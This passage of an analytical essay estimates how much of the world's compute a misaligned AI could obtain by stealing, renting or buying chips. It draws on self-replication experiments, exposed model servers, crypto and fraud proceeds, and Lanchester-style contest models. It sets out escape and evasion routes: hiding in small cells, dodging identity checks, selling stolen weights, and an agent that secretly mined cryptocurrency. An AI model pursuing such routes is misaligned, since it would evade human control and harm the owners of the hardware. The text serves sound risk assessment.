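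Such a chain could in theory grow very fast. If every copy made another each hour and none failed, one machine would become more than 130,000 in 17 hours. Actual success rates were much lower. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, although a persistent agent could try again. The copies would also soon run out of suitable machines, which is an even greater obstacle.

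Air and colleagues think that finding machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their prompt named the target, so the agents did not have to search. Every target had suitable chips and enough storage, which only a small fraction of internet servers have. The targets also lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company would use, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. But the researchers did not train any model for the task or tune their prompts to a particular Qwen model, so a determined attacker might do better.

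The experiment measured ability, not whether a model would try this without a prompt. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. For Claude and GPT, the experiment also showed an ability more limited than self-replication. Opus 4.6 installed a weaker model from another company rather than a copy of itself, and that model might not share Opus's goals.

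### What the exposed model servers could run

Some machines on the internet already run language models and accept requests from strangers. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 of them in 130 countries. All were running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but users can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the machines were in China.

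The total greatly overstates how many machines were available at once. It counts every machine seen over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 machines accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a similar number, 21,100, for a single day. SentinelLABS also identified about 5,000 highly capable machines with an average uptime of 87%.

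Most of these machines are small. The most common models have 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the models are compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. A compressed model with 14 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer, while Kimi K3 takes up 200 times as much.

A mid-range graphics card performs about a tenth as many operations per second as an H100. If every machine in the persistent core had one, they would have about 2,300 H100e in total, or 0.014% of the world's compute. The 5,000 best would have about 500 H100e. These rough estimates are probably too high, since many of the machines are cheap rented servers that may have no graphics card, though a few may have large AI chips, which would raise the total. Even if all 175,000 machines had a mid-range card and were running at once, they would have only 0.1% of the world's compute.

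The persistent core could run about 23,000 copies of a small model if each machine ran one. That is more than twice the number of agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the copies would be far less capable. The smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiment had 27 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest models in the most common size range. SentinelLABS expects criminals to use the exposed machines for work that needs volume more than skill, such as writing spam and fraudulent emails.

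The machines may be more useful to an AI for reaching other systems than for thinking. On nearly half of them, the model can use other software, so a request to it may run code or look up data. Many are on home networks, and websites tend to treat traffic from homes as legitimate. The machines would also be hard to shut down, because no single company controls them and the researchers could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth. An AI that relied on them would have only a small amount of compute, but defenders might never remove all of it.

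### Why theft is hard to scale

The amounts of compute in these cases are small by any measure:

| Holding | H100e | Share of 16 million | Duration | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face servers | 0 to 820 | at most 0.005% | about two days | probably no large model |
| METR's key | at most 480 | 0.003% | three weeks | the developer's public models |
| Palisade's chain of four machines | 2 | 0.00001% | under three hours | Qwen3.6-27B |
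| Persistent exposed servers | about 2,300 | 0.014% | months, with interruptions | small models |

An AI cannot easily run a large model on small machines by splitting it across many of them. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill about 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Each card would store part of the model, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. Inside an eight-chip machine, the links between chips are so fast that this takes a tiny fraction of a second. If the cards were in different homes, with a 20-millisecond delay between each card and the next, each token would take at least 1.2 seconds. Generating 300,000 tokens, the equivalent of an hour of human work, would then take more than four days.

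The group could work on many sessions at once, so its total output would fall less than the speed of each session. But it would keep breaking down. If each machine was available 87% of the time, as the best exposed servers were, and they failed independently, all 60 would be available together only about one four-thousandth of the time. The AI would need spare machines for every part of the model, and more compute to manage them.

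Sending the weights to a new machine is also slow. Kimi K3's weights would take 31 hours to arrive over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and the 119 gigabytes of the largest Qwen model would take more than two and a half hours.

A machine that can run a large model by itself avoids these problems, but its owner is more likely to notice an intruder. Companies usually keep such expensive chips busy, so the intruder's copies would slow down other work. At the Blackwell figure given earlier, an eight-chip machine draws about 17 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen homes. The owner could see a sudden rise in power use even without knowing which program caused it.

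Owners who discover intruders remove them, so a thief has to keep finding new machines:

**machines held = new break-ins per day × days before the owner ends each one**

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. To hold 1% of the end-2025 stock, an AI would need 8,000 eight-chip machines. If it lost each one after 10 days, it would have to break into 800 new ones every day, or about 4,000 if owners reacted as quickly as Hugging Face did. A campaign of that size would attract attention long before it reached 1%, and the owners of the remaining machines would start looking for it.

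An intruder with administrator rights over a large data centre would not face these hardware limits, though the operator could still shut off the machines. None of the 2026 episodes came near that scale.

Hardware limits are also loosening as small models improve. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never copied itself, but its successor, with the same number of weights and on the same single chip, succeeded in 13% of runs. Air and colleagues say the successor and Qwen3.6-27B are both small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. A copy running on a stolen card can now do more than it could a year ago, even though the card adds no more H100e.

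## Renting and buying chips

An AI that steals machines loses them once their owners notice, but one that pays for them can keep them for years. Companies already rent large amounts of compute. In May 2026, Anthropic rented a whole data centre from a rival, with about 300,000 H100e, or 1.9% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Renting 1% of that total costs between $3.5 billion and $7 billion a year, and no known AI has earned close to that much by itself. Smugglers have moved about 4% of the total, but they had rich customers and a country where the chips could run undisturbed.

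### How Anthropic rented Colossus 1

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips drawing over 300 megawatts, and Anthropic expected access within the month. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e, slightly more than the 280,000 in Epoch's list of sites. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the contract increased its compute by about a quarter of that amount within weeks.

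SpaceX had a data centre to spare partly because of technical trouble. It struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A tenant that didn't link the site to others could avoid some of those problems.

The deal soon grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told American regulators. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. By October, the companies had amended the agreements, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the chips in December.

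Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium. If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $2.50 used earlier to value stolen credits. But the June terms included about 105,000 chips beyond those at Colossus 1. If those were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, Anthropic was renting about 560,000 H100e, or 3.5% of the end-2025 stock, at a much smaller premium, for about $3 per H100e-hour.

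The filings do not give a chip count for the October terms, but we can guess it from the price. At $3 to $4.80 per H100e-hour, $3.1 billion a month pays for 0.9 to 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic would then be renting about as much compute from one competitor as it used in total a year earlier. That would be 2 to 3.5% of the 40 million H100e in the world at the end of 2026.

SpaceX still owns the chips and can take them back. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX therefore has little reason to keep renting to a customer it distrusts.

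A misaligned AI with hidden influence over Anthropic's fleet would have gained Colossus 1 when the company did, without paying or signing anything. An AI acting by itself would need money, a willing seller and a legal name to sign the contract with.

### What one per cent costs

The cost of a share depends on the number of chips and the going rent:

**annual rent = H100e × 8,760 hours × price per H100e-hour**

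One per cent of the end-2025 stock is 160,000 H100e. At $2.50 per H100e-hour, renting that many for a year costs about $3.5 billion.

Rents in late 2026 were mostly higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers rented H100s for $2.74 an hour, while providers advertised them at a median of $3.53. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, puts two price indexes for the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $6.62 and $8.92 an hour in early December. Both had risen over the previous three months.

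SpaceX was charging more than either index. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the company had cut the hourly rent per chip for small groups of Blackwells from about $15 to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep renting, at about $5 an hour each from early 2027.

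The table converts these prices to H100e, counting a Blackwell as 2.5 and an H200 as one.

| Price | Per H100e-hour | 1% of end-2025 stock for a year | 1% of end-2026 stock for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | $2.50 | $3.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| B200, lower index | $2.65 | $3.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | $3.8 billion | $9.6 billion |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $4.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
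| B200, higher index | $3.57 | $5.0 billion | $12.5 billion |
| SpaceX's Blackwells | $4.00–4.80 | $5.6–6.7 billion | $14.0–16.8 billion |
| SpaceX's H200s | $5.00 | $7.0 billion | $17.5 billion |

SpaceX was asking nearly twice the H100 rent for an H200, although the two chips perform the same number of operations per second. The H200 has more memory, which helps with inference, but differences in date, contract length and cluster size probably matter too.

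Customers who need chips quickly also tend to pay more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for costlier short-term compute at $5.0 billion for one quarter. An AI that expected to be discovered would probably also want chips quickly and lack Anthropic's bargaining power.

Buying is cheaper than renting if the buyer can keep the chips running for several years. At $28,000 each, 160,000 H100s cost about $4.5 billion, little more than a year's rent at the lower prices. But the buyer also needs servers, a building, technicians and about 230 megawatts of power. An AI with no legal identity and no staff would find it much easier to rent.

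### How much is free to rent

Nobody publishes a vacancy rate for AI chips, but there are some signs that the market is tight. Epoch AI reported in May that chip rents had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests that few chips were idle. In its share prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that its suppliers, which also have AI products, might put their own needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

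By late November, some capacity was becoming available. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s are about 0.3% of the end-2025 stock. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers saw AI start-ups quietly trying to sublet servers they had committed to rent.

The largest addition to supply may come from data centres that have dropped Chinese customers because of new American rules. Сизов reports that the head of General Compute, a small cloud company, guessed that about a gigawatt might return to the market and did not expect a glut. A gigawatt can power about 690,000 H100e using H100s, or 1.2 million H100e using Blackwells.

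Together with SpaceX's H200s, that makes 740,000 to 1.26 million H100e, or about 2 to 3% of the end-2026 stock. This estimate is weak because most of it rests on one executive's guess and the chips will not all be free at the same time. If it is right, an AI that wanted 1% of the end-2026 stock would have to rent between a third and a half of the compute on offer. That would be more compute than Colossus 1 holds, and brokers and journalists would want to know who the new customer was.

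A small customer would attract no such interest. An eight-chip machine that counts as 20 H100e is a routine order and costs $50 an hour to rent at $2.50 per H100e-hour.

### Where an AI would get the money

METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could. According to 80,000 Hours, the model made nothing in four runs. The $5,000 would have rented a 20-H100e machine for 100 hours, so a copy paying for its own hardware would have run out of money at about the time the test ended.

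The same account describes a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs had an AI manage. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. The shop also closed for three days because the AI made mistakes in scheduling staff.

Both results date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. They also measure lawful business run without human help, which requires the kind of judgement METR found agents lacked. An AI with human partners, or one willing to commit fraud, might have done better.

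An AI would not have to earn much to keep going. imec's machine ran 16 sessions of Kimi K3, so at $50 an hour each session costs about $3.13 an hour:

**surplus per session-hour = earnings per hour − (price per H100e-hour ÷ sessions per H100e)**

A session that earned $10 an hour by writing software would cover its own cost and that of two more sessions. An AI that reinvested its surplus could grow very fast. If it doubled its chips every month, it would go from one machine to 160,000 H100e in 13 months.

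Such growth would depend on finding customers just as quickly. Anthropic, with some of the world's best models and a large sales staff, took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. An unknown seller with a weaker model would probably make less. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI tokens fell, which would also squeeze the margins of a seller that rents its chips.

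Some AI agents have held substantial sums in cryptocurrency, which needs no bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose wallet contained a joke currency that the agent promoted until the holding was worth over $1 million. However, people had given it the wallet, and the holding's value depended on other people continuing to buy the currency.

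Agents can lose money just as easily. Another agent in the same paper meant to tip someone $100 but sent $450,000 worth of tokens. An attacker tricked a third agent into handing over $100,000.

Marino and Juels also mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Mining on AI chips usually earns less than the chips cost to rent, so it makes sense mainly on machines that someone else pays for.

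Crime brings in far more money than these agents ever held, and its known proceeds give a rough ceiling on what an AI could make from it. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted a total of about $814 million in ransomware payments in 2024. In the same year, the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime.

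| Sum of money | Amount | H100e for a year at $2.50 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's stake for Opus 4.7 | $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.000001% |
| Terminal of Truths' holding | $1 million | 46 | 0.0003% |
| Ransomware payments, 2024 | $814 million | 37,000 | 0.2% |
| Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 68,000 | 0.4% |
| Internet crime losses reported to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | 758,000 | 4.7% |

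An AI that carried out the Bybit theft and spent all the money on chips would have less than half of one per cent of the end-2025 stock for a year. In practice it would have less, because launderers take a cut and investigators freeze some of the money. The FBI's total covers losses by hundreds of thousands of victims to many unconnected criminals, so no single group has had anything close to that income. A highly capable AI might automate fraud on a larger scale than any gang has managed, but its victims and their banks would react as the losses grew.

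### What chip smugglers managed

Chip smuggling into China is the best-measured case of anyone covertly acquiring a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, about 4% of the common total, with a range from 1.8% to 10%. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If each chip counts as one H100e, 140,000 chips are 0.9% of the end-2025 stock.

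At $28,000 per H100e, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would have cost about $18 billion, excluding the smugglers' profits. Individual operations were much smaller. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them relabelled with the name of a fake company. That is fewer than 6,000 chips, or less than 0.04% of the common total.

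Smuggling shows that sellers and customs officers can miss billions of dollars' worth of chips. It is a less useful guide to what an AI could do, because the smugglers had several advantages:

- Their customers were real companies with a great deal of money and a legitimate use for the chips.
- They had people who could sign for deliveries, rent warehouses and drive lorries.
- They had to hide the chips only until they reached China, where the owners could install them in ordinary data centres and run them for years.

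The last of these probably matters most. The American government wanted to stop the chips, but it could not send anyone to switch them off once they had arrived. In any country whose government wanted to stop it, a misaligned AI would have to hide the purchase and keep hiding what the chips were doing. China's government would have as much reason as America's to shut down an AI that nobody controlled.

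Unlike the smugglers, an AI could use chips without moving them. Many Chinese companies did this legally by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The owners of smuggled chips might also rent them to an AI without asking questions, since they already have reasons to avoid official attention. But Chinese developers are short of compute, so the AI would have to outbid them.

### What identity checks would catch

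Large cloud companies know a fair amount about their customers. A new customer usually gives a name, a phone number and a payment card, and the provider checks the name against sanctions lists. New customers generally cannot start large AI machines until the provider raises their account limit. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract, and the provider will check that the customer can pay.

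These checks would probably stop an AI that used a made-up company to order 10,000 chips. They work much less well on small orders. Smaller providers compete partly by making it easy to sign up, and some accept cryptocurrency. One participant in an online debate about this question reported having just rented three machines with eight H100s each, without an identity check. At $2.50 an hour each, those 24 H100e would cost about $60 an hour.

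Identity checks also fail when an AI acts through a real person or company. An AI could pay someone to open an account, or persuade them that they were opening it for an ordinary start-up. An AI agent that already worked for a company could order machines through the company's account, and the provider would see only a long-standing customer buying a little more than usual.

Payments offer another check. Banks must identify their customers and can freeze their accounts. Cryptocurrency has no central body that can do this, but Marino and Juels note that governments can regulate the exchanges where people convert it to dollars. The issuers of some digital currencies tied to the dollar can also freeze funds. Users get around these controls through exchanges with weak checks and through mixing services, which hide where money came from. Buyers also don't need an exchange if a chip seller accepts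 cryptocurrency directly.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

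The rule seems to be affecting known customers. Сизов reports that companies selling AI inference have cut ties with Chinese clients, and that the price of chips rented on demand dipped slightly when the rule arrived. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign chips (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

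Such a rule would catch a misaligned AI only by accident. It depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of compute, so an AI that rented a few machines through an American front company would not trigger it. The rule may still help indirectly, because data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns their larger customers. An operator that checks who is behind shell companies, looking for Chinese owners, may also notice a customer with no real owner.

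### How much the market would let through

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Some argue that a roughly human-level rogue AI might be hard to shut down completely, even with a coordinated worldwide effort, and that keeping it from getting any chips would take extreme measures. Data-centre chips and powerful gaming cards are scattered around the world, and nobody tracks most of them. An AI with money could recruit people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake start-ups. If the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards, other countries might keep selling them. The AI could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own accounts and security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Police forces have rarely managed to eliminate hacker networks or insurgent groups completely.

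Others reply that governments and sellers can control payments for compute more easily than they can stop the crimes that raise the money. They also think a larger operation would be easier to detect because it leaves more traces. Frontier developers would have vastly more chips than a rogue AI. Unless governments had slowed those developers down, the AI would need to be exceptionally good at either gathering resources or improving itself to keep up. Governments that could agree on such a slowdown could probably also agree to restrict sales to rogue AIs.

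The first group doubts that last step. Pausing a handful of companies with known addresses may be easier than finding hundreds of hidden cells, and powerful AIs at large could make a pause harder to sustain.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. The researcher who argued most fully that rogue AIs would be hard to shut down explicitly did not claim that they could get 5% or more of the world's chips. He expected the world to deny them most of the supply, and thought their position would worsen as sellers handled newer chips more carefully.

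Rough numbers make both positions plausible. Three eight-H100 machines together have 1.9 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold Kimi K3's weights with some room to spare. A hundred cells of that size would have 2,400 H100e, or 0.015% of the end-2025 stock, and would cost about $53 million a year to rent at $2.50 per H100e-hour. A successful ransomware gang can make that much, and each cell would look like a small start-up. To hold 5% of the stock, the AI would need more than 33,000 cells and $17.5 billion a year.

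An AI running in small cells could still use a large model. Suppose its weights took up 10 terabytes, about seven times as much as Kimi K3's, and it split them across 20 eight-H100 machines in one data centre. Each machine would pass only about 32 kilobytes per token to the next, so an ordinary link of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Allowing for delays, the group might produce half that, with its chips working at about a quarter of their full speed. It would have 160 H100e, or 0.001% of the end-2025 stock, and would cost $400 an hour. Splitting a model across home computers would make each session very slow, but renting machines in the same building would largely avoid this delay.

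## Whether more compute wins contests in proportion

Compute share would be an ideal measure of power if an AI with 1% of the world's chips had about a 1% chance of getting its way. The board game Hex comes close, since a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Other contests are far from proportional. In a battle where many fighters can attack one, an AI with 1% of the fighters would need each to be 9,801 times as effective to match the other side. Extra compute can also improve accuracy very little. In a 2026 study, thirty copies of a small language model estimated quantities as a group, and their error was typically only 1.7% lower than a single copy's.

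No AI has yet fought anyone for the world's compute, so the evidence comes from theory, games and laboratory tasks.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the best-known argument for proportionality in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group copied the AI's methods, each should do as well as the AI on average, so humans would end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. They might do better by cooperating against the AI.

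The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano assumes rather than proves that whatever an AI does to gain influence, a human group of similar size can do something that gains about as much. The humans' influence also has to be flexible, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

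Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to align capable AI. Their 99% of the chips would then run weaker or misaligned systems. People are also physically fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them with a disease, for example, and they could not make the same threat against software. An AI might also talk people into giving up control, or human values might drift over time.

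Another problem is that one side may fear a destructive fight more than the other. Wei Dai illustrated this with a game in a comment, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. A can also surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

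B would press the button if it got the chance, because 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. Although both players have the same weapon, B wins everything without using it. Humans would be in A's position if they preferred life under a misaligned AI to a serious risk of extinction.

### A rogue AI that starts far behind

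Misaligned AIs start with almost no power. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes humanity as holding 100% of the power today, so an AI can gain power only if people first irreversibly give some up. The argument then depends on how fast an AI's small share of power can grow.

Mark Xu worked through an example based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. In Xu's *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create an AI called Alice, and a copy of Alice escapes onto the internet. Alpha starts with between 100 and 1,000,000 times the resources of the escaped copy. Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, or 10,000 times less than the fund has. If the employee grows twice as fast as the fund, catching up takes 13 years:

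**years to catch up = log(starting gap) ÷ log(relative growth per year)**

At the same relative growth, a 100-fold gap takes about 7 years to close and a million-fold gap about 20. The 13-year figure is correct only if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the fund grew by 10% a year and the employee's money by 20%, also twice the rate, closing the original gap would take about 106 years.

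OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 times as large as a single 20-H100e machine. By the same calculation, an AI that holds one such machine would need 16 years to catch up, even if its chips doubled relative to the fleet every year. If the fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, the AI would have to multiply its own chips fivefold every year to sustain that relative doubling.

Xu's main point, though, is that this count omits the rogue's most valuable asset. Alice has its own weights, much as the hedge fund's employee knows the fund's trading strategies. A rival company called Beta might pay a great deal for those weights. Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice's services is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta takes 10 to 50% of the market. Xu therefore values the weights at between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. But these assumptions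 give a maximum of $750 billion, and the $1.5 trillion figure is possible only if competition doesn't reduce profits.

Even $50 billion would rent 2.3 million H100e for a year at $2.50 an hour, or 14% of the world's end-2025 stock, if owners had that many to rent out. But Beta could take the weights and refuse to pay, since Alice could hardly sue. Alpha could sue Beta, and governments might seize the weights. The price of the weights would also fall quickly. Epoch AI found that a given level of AI performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year, which suggests that a rogue has months, not years, to sell.

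### Deriving Lanchester's laws

Christiano's argument is about long-run influence. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied the narrower question of how two forces wear each other down in a fight. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers still fighting on the first and second sides, *a* the rate at which each member of the first side destroys members of the second, and *b* the rate at which each member of the second destroys members of the first.

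With rifles, every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

**d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA***

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the fight. Side A therefore wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*² at the start, and the two sides are evenly matched when

**_a_ ÷ _b_ = (_B_ ÷ _A_)²**

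This is the square law. Numbers count twice because extra soldiers do more damage and also leave fewer enemies to shoot back.

If both sides fire blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many targets it presents:

**d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB***

The same steps show that *aA* − *bB* stays constant, so the sides are evenly matched when *a* ÷ *b* = *B* ÷ *A*. This is the linear law, which also describes a series of duels with swords or spears, in which the larger army's spare soldiers have to wait their turn.

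If 9,900 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger army loses 100 soldiers under the linear law and about one under the square law.

An AI that held a small share of the total strength, and faced everyone else at once, would need these advantages in quality to break even:

| AI's share of strength | Similar holding at the end of 2025 | Quality edge, linear law | Quality edge, square law |
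|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | one researcher's allocation | about 27,000 | about 710 million |
| 1% | 160,000 H100e | 99 | 9,801 |
| 2.9% | the New Carlisle campus | 33 | about 1,100 |
| 10% | roughly Google DeepMind's chips | 9 | 81 |

Military analysts sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 because real battles mix aimed and blind fire. With that exponent, an AI would need a 985-fold edge if it held 1% of world compute and a 27-fold edge if it held 10%.

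The table treats each chip as one soldier. If an AI runs more copies per chip than its opponents do, the extra copies add to its numbers, which count for more than quality under the square law. An AI with 1% of the chips and ten times as many copies per chip is outnumbered 9.9 to 1. It then needs a 98-fold advantage in quality, compared with 9,801-fold if both sides ran the same number of copies per chip.

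Opponents also lose much of their advantage if they fight separately. Under the square law, an AI with 10% of the strength facing nine groups with 10% each needs an edge of 9 if it can fight them one at a time, but 81 if they fight together. For an AI with 1% facing 99 equal groups, the edge falls from 9,801 to 99 if it can fight them one at a time. Christiano's 99 groups would therefore be much safer if they joined forces instead of only copying the AI separately.

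### Which conflicts between AIs would fit

How much a group gains from being larger depends on whether its extra fighters can join in. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes of fighting between groups of animals. In one, animals fight separate duels while the larger group's extra members stand aside, and individual ability may decide the outcome. In the other, several animals gang up on one, and group size can matter disproportionately.

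The square law might fit two groups of AI agents that try to break into each other's servers and shut them down, if each group knew where the other's servers were and many agents could attack the same server at once. Each server a group lost would then weaken its next attack.

The linear law fits better if each side searches at random for the other's hidden machines, because each side finds more machines when the other has more hidden. It also fits a company that assigns one monitoring agent to each working agent, because when one working agent misbehaves, the other monitors make no difference unless they can intervene.

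Often only one side is hidden. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) combined the two laws for this case. Guerrillas in ambush aim at soldiers they can see, while the soldiers shoot into an area where the guerrillas might be. Deitchman showed that guerrillas can beat an army with more troops and better weapons overall.

For AIs, imagine that some rogue copies hide among *N* ordinary programs and that defenders check programs at random. If one check takes a defender as long as one aimed attack takes a rogue copy, the defenders win only if

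**defenders² > 2 × *N* × rogue copies**

With 100 rogue copies among a million programs, this requires more than 14,000 defenders, or over 140 for each rogue. If better records narrow the search to 10,000 programs, about 1,400 defenders are enough. Searching 100 times fewer programs therefore helps as much as having ten times as many defenders.

Many conflicts would fit none of these equations. In Lanchester's equations, losses are permanent, but an AI can restart a deleted copy from its saved weights within minutes, so destroying copies does little unless the attacker also takes the chips or destroys the weights. An operator who cuts the power to a data centre stops every copy there at once, however many there are. And if the two sides are racing to find one flaw in a piece of software, neither wears the other down.

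### Twice the compute in Hex

Hex offers a cleaner test because researchers can give two players different amounts of compute and count the wins. The players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and whoever connects their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Jones varied the size of the networks and the length of training, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had the versions play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing.

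Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. A rating difference *d* predicts the stronger player's chance of winning:

**chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))**

Doubling compute adds about 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounds this to two-thirds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling in two more board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

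A simple model also gives two-thirds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the total compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that each Hex player might in effect have a pool of strategies as large as its compute, though the match could be a coincidence. The measured 500 points imply slightly worse odds for the weaker player, which would win about 0.3% of games with a 1% share of the compute and 6% with a 10% share.

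An AI with a 1% chance of success has a much better prospect than it would under Lanchester's laws, where a smaller force of equal quality always loses. If it could make 100 independent attempts, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But it would need to survive its failures, and a developer that caught it would probably not allow that many attempts.

Jones's main result concerns the compute used in training, whereas compute share mostly determines how many copies an AI can run afterwards. In a second experiment, Jones also varied the compute used after training, by letting trained players search more or fewer possible continuations before each move. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much searching. This implies that a tenfold increase in search adds about 425 Elo points, and that a player searching twice as much as an otherwise equal opponent has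 a 68% chance of winning.

That exchange rate favours a rogue AI with stolen weights, because the weights keep the benefit of all the compute its developer spent on training. If the Hex figures applied, a player with 1/99 of its opponent's search compute could make up for it by using a model trained with about 50 times as much compute as its opponent's. In Hex, more compute did not improve play below a certain amount of training or once play was perfect. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size, so in contests much more complicated than Hex, extra compute may keep helping up to a much higher level.

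### Giving up a queen in chess

Chess players have long evened out games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), a blogger called titotal used this handicap to test whether superior skill can overcome a lack of resources. Titotal gave their own rating as roughly 1,100 and that of the chess engine Stockfish 14 as about 3,549. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives titotal about one chance in a million of winning.

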